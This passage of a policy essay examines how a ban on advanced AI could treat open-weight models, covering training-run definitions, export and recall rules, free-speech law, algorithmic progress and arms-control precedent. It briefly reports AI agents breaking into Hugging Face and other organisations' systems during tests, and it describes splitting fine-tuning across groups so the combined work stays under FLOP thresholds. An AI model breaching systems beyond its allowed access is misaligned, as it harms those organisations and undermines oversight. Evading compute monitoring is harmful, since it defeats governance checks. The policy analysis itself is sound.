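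Davidson and colleagues warn that such improvements may be hard to govern because so many people could develop them. A ban would worsen this problem in one respect, because programmers who could no longer train better models would have more reason to look for better ways of using the old ones. One good method may also improve many released models at once.

### Which methods count as a training run

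Article II of the MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Merging, distillation and run-time methods fit this definition to different degrees.

| Method | Changes weights? | A training run? | Computation in an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging or task arithmetic with shares fixed in advance | Yes | Doubtful | 6 × 10^13 FLOP to merge ten copies of K3 |
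| Evolutionary merging | Yes | Yes | 10^19 FLOP to test 1,000 recipes for a 7-billion-weight model |
| Distillation | Yes, the student's | Student's training yes, teacher's writing no | 9 × 10^19 FLOP for the student, 7 × 10^19 for the teacher |
| Prompts, tools and repeated attempts | No | No | Inference only |

Evolutionary merging searches for weights that score well on tests, so the definition covers it. The program that rearranges layers doesn't change the value of any weight, but the draft defines parameters broadly, as specifications of how information moves through the network, and these arguably include the order of the layers.

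Plain averaging doesn't optimise anything. Someone picks the shares, and the computer applies a formula once. But trying five values of λ and keeping the best, as Ilharco and colleagues did on a larger scale, is a small search. Two people could therefore produce identical weights, one by picking λ once and the other by searching, and only the second would have carried out a training run.

In practice, neither of them would have to report it. Merging ten copies of K3 by task arithmetic takes about 20 additions and subtractions per weight, roughly as much computation as K3 needs to write 270 tokens. The evolutionary search in the table uses about 1/700 of the monitoring threshold, even assuming that the model made from each recipe answers 1,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each. Rewording the definition to cover every change to a model's weights would achieve little unless the threshold were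 also much lower. The new wording would also cover quantisation, which people need to run released models on modest hardware.

Merging matters more to the FLOP limits when people use it to split up a larger project. Ten groups with undeclared clusters could each spend a week fine-tuning a copy of the same model on a different subject, staying just under 10^22 FLOP, and then merge the results. Together they would have used about 10^23 FLOP, the ceiling for post-training, without asking anyone for approval. The results of Cai and colleagues suggest that merging would lose a good part of what the groups had trained. Article VIII restricts research into decentralised training that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and into training methods designed to evade the FLOP thresholds. Governments could use it to ban the publication of a merging method that lost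 much less.

Article II of the draft defines the methods used to create frontier models and excludes those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Yet the commentary to Article VIII would restrict research on inference algorithms. Some methods resemble both prompting and training. For example, a user can train a short list of numbers that the program feeds to the model ahead of each request. The list works like a prompt but is produced by gradient-based training, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Scher and colleagues would have to decide whether those numbers are parameters of the model.

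## What law can still forbid once weights are public

Limits on training don't affect people who only run a released model, so a government that wants to restrict those people has to act somewhere else. The table lists seven places where it could. They differ mainly in how many people a rule would have to bind and how likely anyone would be to notice a breach.

| Where the state acts | Whom the rule binds | How a breach comes to light | What the rule leaves untouched |
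|---|---|---|---|
| New releases | Developers | The model appears online | Everything already public |
| Repositories | Hugging Face, ModelScope, GitHub and similar sites | Anyone can search the site | Torrents, private copies, sites in other countries |
| Cloud hosting | Companies that sell access to models or rent out chips | Price lists, customer records | People with their own hardware |
| Commercial use | Businesses and public bodies | Audits, employees, lawsuits | Individuals, criminals, renamed derivatives |
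| Possession | Everyone with a copy | Searches of seized devices | Nearly all holders who keep quiet |
| Harmful use | Whoever does the harm | Victims and investigators | Preparation that nobody notices |
| Chips | Chip makers, exporters, data centres | Export records, inspections | Home computers, small clusters bought earlier |

### New releases

A regulator would learn of an illegal release within hours, because weights are published openly and the strongest open models come from well-known companies. By then people would have copies, so a rule on new releases has to work beforehand, by requiring approval or by threatening penalties so large that companies ask the regulator first.

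In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its first export control on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Commerce saw little point in controlling models that foreigners could match by downloading an open one, so each stronger open release could have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, compares controls that leave published weights alone to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online. The comparison may understate the problem, since the weights are the finished product.

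China's draft export rules contain a similar exemption. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. One entry would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten.

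ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology, compared these tests with existing models. Every Chinese model was well below the FLOP threshold, with the largest having used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had enough parameters to meet the parameter test. The top-ten test is the vaguest and could cover the most models. It doesn't name a ranking body, and one of its measures is how much people use a model, so a weaker but popular model might qualify.

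The draft exempts any AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or an academic paper, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). K3's published weights would therefore fall outside the controls, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules are final. The exemption presumably requires lawful publication, since otherwise a developer could exempt a model by publishing it illegally.

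New open releases of restricted models might get a licence automatically. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". If the final rules keep that provision, Moonshot could still publish a successor to K3, though the government would know about it first. But automatic approval is available only for technologies on the restricted list, and the prohibited list includes AI tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. This helps explain why several Chinese developers have weakened their models' hacking skills before release.

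The consultation closed on November 15. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But one part took effect on October 16, requiring exporters to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of such a transfer. It is less clear whether uploading weights to Hugging Face counts. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

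The United States has no published rule of this kind. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for new models as a "de facto" licensing system, but the administration had not released the text by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. An American licensing rule would also bind mainly American developers. If Moonshot ignored it, the US government could only pressure Moonshot's business or the companies that distribute its files.

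### Orders to shut down or recall a model

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping only the copies and derivatives that the developer controls, so a company that had published a model's weights could have complied by switching off its own servers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

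Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act defines recalling an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or taking it out of service or disabling its use. It does not separately define recall for models. On this wording, a provider could probably satisfy the Commission by deleting its repository, closing its own service, and asking hosts and known users to stop, even if thousands of copies survived.

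Özcan and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. A model that the European Commission wanted recalled could therefore remain legal on a server outside the EU.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The government can shut down a closed model with a single order to its developer, as it effectively did with Anthropic's models in June. For an open-weight model like K3, the power to restrict would matter more, if the government could use it against the companies that distribute and host the weights.

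### Repositories and cloud companies

Tech Policy Press argues that bad actors wouldn't necessarily find it easy to get dangerous weights that the US government had outlawed. They would have to download them from a platform like Hugging Face, or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can cover all of these. It responds to the objection that only outlaws would then have the models by arguing that governments ban guns and child pornography despite the same problem.

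People can download open weights through torrents or ModelScope, which don't depend on American companies, and can run a small model on a laptop. The argument that users have to go through American companies is largely right for K3, because few people own a server that can hold it.

A government could regulate repositories with a method from American copyright law, which generally protects a website from liability if it promptly removes a file after the owner complains. A regulator could send the notices instead, listing the fingerprints of the banned files and the names of known derivatives. The list would still miss renamed and converted files. An American notice to ModelScope would have little force without Beijing's help, and Beijing's draft would not apply to anything already public.

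A cloud company that sells access to a banned model is easy to catch, because it has to advertise. A customer who rents chips by the hour and loads a private copy is harder to catch, because the cloud company would have to check who its customers are and what they run, and many businesses would object to that. Just Security, an American law and policy site, warns that export controls on open models would force developers to identify their users, which would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse at home. The objection to identifying users applies less to cloud companies, since they already know who pays them.

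The International Center for Law & Economics maintains that firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse, which counts against banning hosts outright. A company that hosts K3 can watch for attacks and close accounts, but nobody does this on a private server. A complete ban on hosting would push some abusers onto private machines. Running K3 privately would cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so most would probably settle for a weaker model. Running a model with 14 billion weights would cost almost nothing, and the ban would mainly make misuse harder to see.

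### Companies and public bodies that use the models

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has argued that barring companies from hosting or using unapproved models would work, even though nobody can delete the copies. He is probably right about large companies. They have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them, and they would gain little from a banned model when an approved one does nearly the same work.

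The US government already restricts its own use of Chinese AI models. A Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed going further by prohibiting Chinese models in all federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them.

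The report behind these proposals, published jointly by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, compares open models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a 5-billion-dollar programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

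The committees' investigation also suggests that governments can find large users. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, all told the committees about the Chinese models they used. But these are prominent companies that had received letters from Congress. A small firm may not know which model runs inside the software it buys, and no regulator has the staff to ask every firm.

The Trump administration has considered a milder measure. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from November 18, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim is to discourage use of the models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters couldn't establish whether the idea had much support.

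All of these measures sort models by nationality. That may suit worries about espionage or dependence on China, but a ban on superintelligence would have to sort models by capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss is American, and so is Cursor's Composer 2, although Cursor built it from Chinese weights. A ban would need a list of approved or prohibited models, and someone would have to test each new derivative or decide that it inherits its parent's status.

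### Possession and harmful use

Few governments have made it a crime to possess particular software, but there are precedents. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it illegal to possess AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children, with up to five years in prison. The proposal covers tools with a single criminal purpose, and almost nobody would defend owning one. K3 and DeepSeek-R1 are general models that companies, universities and hobbyists downloaded legally. A possession ban of the kind Miotti proposes would make them all offenders unless they deleted their copies.

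Police would find most breaches while searching devices for other reasons. If they caught one private holder in a thousand each year, a holder would have a 98 percent chance of never being caught during a twenty-year ban. If police found a banned model on the computer of someone planning an attack, prosecutors could still use the possession offence to bring a charge before the attack took place. The offence would also deter companies and universities, though a ban on commercial use would already do much of that.

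Harmful use is the simplest thing to forbid, and the law mostly does so already. Hacking a bank is a crime whether the hacker uses K3, a closed model or no model at all. But the police usually learn of such crimes afterwards. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years each for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. A two-year wait for justice may be tolerable for ordinary crime, but prosecution after the fact would not stop a pandemic or an AI system that had escaped human control.

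Criminal law also does little against attackers whose own government protects them. The group behind the espionage campaign that used a DeepSeek model in October has links to China, so an American indictment would probably not lead to a trial.

### Chips

Rules on chips can limit how much people run a released model without mentioning the model. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies requires licences for some new chip shipments. An operator may also need a licence before it starts serving such a company with chips it already owns (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would go further and let Commerce require licences for remote access to chips where it sees a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

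Other bills would restrict chip sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act originally gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences for exports to China. A newer version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Supporters hope to attach this and similar provisions to the annual defence bill.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing chip controls have worked. According to the New York Times, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and on November 23 it put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List.

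The policy has also changed repeatedly. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 Commerce had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, enough for about 55,000 clusters of 16. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Less than a year after the December decision, both parties in Congress were working on a ban. Governments would have to keep their policy much steadier than this for chips to wear out without replacement during a long ban.

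American chip controls are meant to keep computing power from China, and they don't stop anyone in the United States from buying a server and running K3 on it. Only something like the declared facilities in the MIRI draft agreement would prevent that.

### The American argument over open weights

From July 2026 onwards, the American debate was driven by worries that Chinese companies were copying American models and that anyone could download models with dangerous abilities. Uren thought in late July that the administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List over distillation. He also repeated a claim by an anonymous source close to the administration, quoted in Axios, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

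Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026, set out the industry's public position. Its signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and companies that mainly sell closed models, such as OpenAI and Google. Anthropic was not on the published list. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it opposes prohibition. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It also defends distillation as a normal technique and asks for targeted laws against its unlawful uses.

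The letter is weakest where it asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If nobody can reverse a release, the developer can no longer prevent a harm by the time it appears. The letter's argument about defenders is much stronger, as Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack had just shown. Uren adds that the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events by running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept sensitive data in-house and took hours instead of the usual days. He concludes that an outright ban on foreign open models makes no sense, although he expects both governments to limit new releases.

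Anthropic also denied wanting a ban. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post that supports open weights, summarises a statement in which Amodei described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and called for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. According to the post, more than 230 companies and organisations had signed the industry letter by then. Amodei and the signatories differ mostly over whether a test should come before release. Neither position covers a model that fails its test after people have downloaded it.

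US officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies for their open models by November 18, Reuters reported. Commerce put Zhipu, a major developer, on the Entity List in January 2025 for other reasons. Zhipu, which releases its models under the name Z.ai, has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing limits what American companies may sell to Zhipu but doesn't forbid Americans to download its models, so Hugging Face was free to use GLM-5.2.

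Treasury sanctions could be broader, because they can bar Americans from all dealings with a company. But the statute behind most US sanctions doesn't let the president block imports of "information or informational materials", and courts have not settled whether model weights count.

Several bills were pending at the end of the year. One that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would set federal safety standards for the developers of the most powerful models. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to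 the changes. As reporters describe them, neither bill would ban keeping or running a model that is already public.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and Democrats then take over both chambers. Some outside groups want them to go further, including Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders that has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For open-weight models, that authority would be useful mainly before release.

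### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, could make some of these rules harder to enact in the United States than elsewhere. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a military item and required an export licence to post it online, because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because the rule stopped him from publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour, holding that the program's source code was expressive enough for First Amendment protection even though it also does something when a computer runs it. The ruling has no legal force. According to an article on Lawfare, the full court withdrew it to rehear the case, but the government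 settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his code. Other courts still cite the ruling widely.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case over encryption programs he wanted to post on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also allowed the government to defend a restriction by pointing to what the code does.

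This reasoning fits weights poorly. People write and read source code, whereas training sets the weights, and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* discusses the claim that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it would have made weights harder to distribute. Its writers disagree about whether the bill was good policy but agree that the free-speech objection is "quite weak".

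Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be pure speech themselves. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and choose the narrowest means. On this view lawmakers could still regulate AI systems, but they would have to be much more careful about what they forbid.

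*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) treats the question as unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, shows what such protections can look like. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself to defend a refusal. The panel in Bernstein's case faulted the encryption rules for lacking similar safeguards. An office that licensed weights under such terms could not block a release by leaving the application unanswered.

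Of the seven points of control, licences for publication, removal orders to repositories and bans on possession are the most likely to be struck down in court, because they stop people from sharing or keeping information. Laws against hacking, limits on chips and rules about which models a bank may use regulate conduct, so they should be safer. As a foreign company publishing from China, Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want its models may have some, since the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that the government could not make people ask in writing before it delivered their foreign political mail.

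The courts never fully settled the encryption dispute. In January 2000 the US government relaxed its rules to let people publish encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where to find it. China's proposed automatic licences for open releases would work in much the same way.

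## Whether a ban must accept released capability permanently

When the US government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, it accepted that people would publish code it had once treated as a military item. A ban on AI development might similarly have to accept released models. A treaty could do so by making them legal for good, tolerating them until they become dangerous, or outlawing them and planning for the copies that survive.

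### Keeping the old models and capping what people add to them

Scher and colleagues' plan would tolerate released models but limit further training on them. They present this as a compromise that tries to "preserve the safe use of existing AI models". Barnett (2026), who helped draft the plan, adds a political reason in *The Closing Window*, expecting that governments will find it cheaper and easier to restrain AI if people can keep the systems they already use.

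The treaty is meant to tolerate existing models only while they are not dangerous. Scher (2025) said in a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that if they are dangerous, "you have to draw the line in a different place".

The drafters would leave released models alone because they believe that nobody can stop people from using them and that using them is safe enough. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, the second reason would no longer hold, and the treaty would have to stop people from using the model, which its drafters call infeasible. They propose to stop training before anyone creates such a model, but that would not help if the treaty came too late.

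### Outlawing dangerous models despite imperfect enforcement

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that the government should ban any open-weight model that fails a safety review. The Trump administration's voluntary review apparently left out open-weight models, and he wants to include them. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the weights. MacCarthy answers that the same is true of laws against guns, copyright infringement and child pornography. He argues that a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards.

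Released models are more like pirated works and child pornography than guns, because anyone can copy the files. Illegal copies of both still circulate, but respectable businesses and large websites mostly avoid them. These comparisons support a law that makes dangerous models hard to find and risky to use, but they give no reason to expect that it would remove every copy.

How much such a law would achieve depends on which users it stops. Suppose 100,000 people run a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is

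1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

If a ban reduced the number of users to 1,000, and they were no more dangerous than the average user before, the chance would fall to about 1 percent. But the ban would achieve nothing if all the danger came from ten people who ignored it. Peng's objection applies very well to a foreign intelligence agency but much less well to an unskilled person acting on impulse, who would have to find the files on an unfamiliar site and run them without a hosting service.

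The objection that a ban stops only law-abiding users is weakest for loss of control, the worry behind most proposals to ban superintelligence, because a well-meaning company can cause that kind of accident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. All three companies would probably obey a ban, so it would still prevent accidents like these.

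The International Center for Law & Economics thinks governments are regulating the wrong thing. It notes that after the release of K3, Washington threatened sanctions over alleged fraudulent access to Anthropic's service and use of smuggled chips, neither of which requires open weights. The center also disputes a claim by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If Ball is right, supporters of a ban face a trade-off, because open releases would increase the capability available to everyone while slowing progress at the frontier.

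The center would rather spread defensive tools widely, which is a good answer to hacking. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will probably favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a period when AI can carry out attacks but nobody has yet used it to secure the targets.

### Marginal risk and a baseline that rises

Many defenders of open releases argue from marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as the risk that an open release adds beyond existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, publishing one more model adds little risk.

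In OpenAI's tests before release, its gpt-oss-120b model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so releasing gpt-oss-120b seemed to add little risk. But the best models on that test were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which was much less reassuring.

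The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small additions to risk eventually make a large one. Suppose a regulator approves any open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one already released. Five approvals under this rule could raise the best released score by 15 points, about as much as the best closed models gain in a year. The report proposes deciding first how much total risk is tolerable and keeping that limit fixed.

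Evidence on marginal risk is also limited. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each release with existing tools, but finds that most evaluations still don't do so systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add over closed ones. The *Framework* would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier. Because the best open models have trailed the closed ones by several months, few would get that testing, however capable they became.

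A ban on new releases would stop the baseline from rising if it also covered publishing the weights of closed models trained before it began. A company could argue that publishing such a model carried little marginal risk because customers already had access to it. But a government can switch off a closed model, as one effectively did with Anthropic's in June 2026, and can't do so once the weights are public. A regulator should therefore compare a new release only with models that nobody can withdraw.

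Shutting down all the hosts of a released model together would make a large difference. The futility argument against enforcement is about single hosts: closing one achieves little while others stay open, so each can truthfully claim that shutting it down would make no difference.

### When running a model becomes the danger

Barnett draws the opposite lesson from the spread of open weights. He argues that governments should act before a released model becomes dangerous, because they won't be able to undo the release. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett considers some of these reversible, such as AI companies gaining too much political influence, but he rates five "almost impossible" to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

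A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors who watch large data centres can therefore catch training but miss use. To control use, they would have to detect forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor the small clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

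Barnett sets a low bar for calling a model catastrophically dangerous. A model qualifies if it could substantially help to develop a harmful system, or if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm. A released model could therefore come to qualify without any change to its weights, if someone discovered a much better way to fine-tune it. A government using this definition would have to judge each model by what people might later turn it into, which nobody can do with confidence.

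Barnett acknowledges that there are no clear "points of no return" and concludes that governments should be cautious and act early. Sceptics can reply that this advice would have been the same in any earlier year and gives a government no way to tell how much time is left. That is a good reason to doubt any particular deadline, but a weaker objection to the modest steps Barnett proposes for now, such as tracking AI chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Renting would also affect released models, because cloud companies' chips would be far easier to monitor under a future treaty than thousands of private machines.

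### How released capability could lose its value

A released model stays the same, while defenses against it can improve. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 wrote worked on versions whose users had not yet received the fixes, and each attack becomes much less useful once they have. Under a ban, defenders could also keep using the closed models that were ahead of the open ones when the ban began. That lead normally lasts a few months, but under a ban it would last as long as nobody published a better model or greatly improved an old one. Equipment whose makers no longer issue fixes would remain exposed.

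Biological knowledge goes out of date much more slowly than knowledge of software flaws, because people can't update their bodies the way they update software. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. An answer doesn't prove that the method works, but a method that works today will probably still work in twenty years. Chips will wear out in that time, but this limits how much people can do with the models more than whether they can run them at all.

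### Algorithmic progress during a ban

Progress in algorithms works in the other direction, by letting people do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, they reason, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink at the same rate, until home computers became dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They give this as their reason for restricting research as well as training.

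Other estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2× to 6× per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article, gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took various scores on the Artificial Analysis index and, for each score, fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them. The median of these lines gives 16× per year, and a weighted average gives about 60×.

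The method is fragile because each line rests on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that if one model needs a fifth of the computation of another released a month earlier, the trend works out at an absurd 5^12, or 244 million, times a year. MIRI's post found rates for individual scores ranging from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic on LessWrong, where the post also appeared, argued that this wide spread showed the method was unreliable. The post's writer repeated the analysis without two models that the critic thought had distorted it, and the average fell to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low.

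The critic also forecast that, over the year to September 2026, the compute needed to train a model matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall from an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23, roughly a thirteenth as much. That would take it from far above the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models to well below it.

If progress multiplies efficiency by *r* each year, the time it takes to gain a factor of *F* is

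years = log *F* ÷ log *r*

The table applies this to two cases. In one, a run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP becomes as productive as a run 1,000 times larger was when the ban began. In the other, a single H100 does the training work that took 16 when the ban began. The rate of 1.3 is an assumption about how much progress might continue if research restrictions worked fairly well.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^27 | Years until one H100 does the work of 16 |
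|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 26 | 11 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The faster rates probably don't apply to a long ban. MIRI's post measures catching up, which means using less computation to reach a level someone has already reached. This is easier than moving the frontier, partly because a smaller model can learn from a stronger one's outputs. During a ban, the rates of 16 and 60 would therefore describe how quickly small runs could approach the best closed models that existed when the ban began. To go beyond those models, people would need new methods and would have no stronger model to learn from.

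Progress might also slow because it has depended on growing training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. One was the switch to transformers, the architecture that modern language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If nobody could train larger models, those gains would stop growing. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion extends them to 10^23, which Epoch AI's article calls a heroic extrapolation. A separate study, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also found that the largest advances took a great deal of computing power to develop and test.

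*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a less reassuring estimate of how much research a cap on computing power would prevent. Barnett listed 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power used to develop each one. A limit of eight H100s per research team, half of what the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would still have allowed about half of the methods. The estimates cover only published experiments, not failed attempts, so the real requirements were higher. But researchers working under a cap would also learn to use less computing power.

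The computing power needed to develop a typical new method has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP to develop, and a cap on computing power might then slow research considerably. A cap would do less to stop people from improving training data. Epoch AI's article attributes much of recent progress to better data, including text written by other models. People could keep producing such text with released models, although a small cluster can't produce very much.

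Restrictions on research would therefore matter a lot, and they are among the weakest parts of the MIRI plan. In his talk, Scher called verifying them one of the plan's big question marks. The drafters count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and encouraging whistleblowers. Verification would become much harder if AI systems could do the research themselves.

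Even a successful restriction would not keep the floor fixed for decades. If efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, it would still grow 190-fold in twenty years. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the same growth would take less than five years. The drafters would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and each reduction would bring smaller and more ordinary computers under monitoring.

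### What arms control could count

Treaties have removed weapons that already existed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that its members had to scrap. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each gave up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years to check the reductions.

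These treaties covered objects that inspectors could count and that were hard to replace. When a country scrapped a battleship, its rivals could see that the ship was gone. Deleting a model file does not prove that no other copies exist. Barnett's 2026 paper explains that the same problem arises even with a closed model that its developer wants to destroy. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and an insider could have taken any of them. Nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that all of them are gone.

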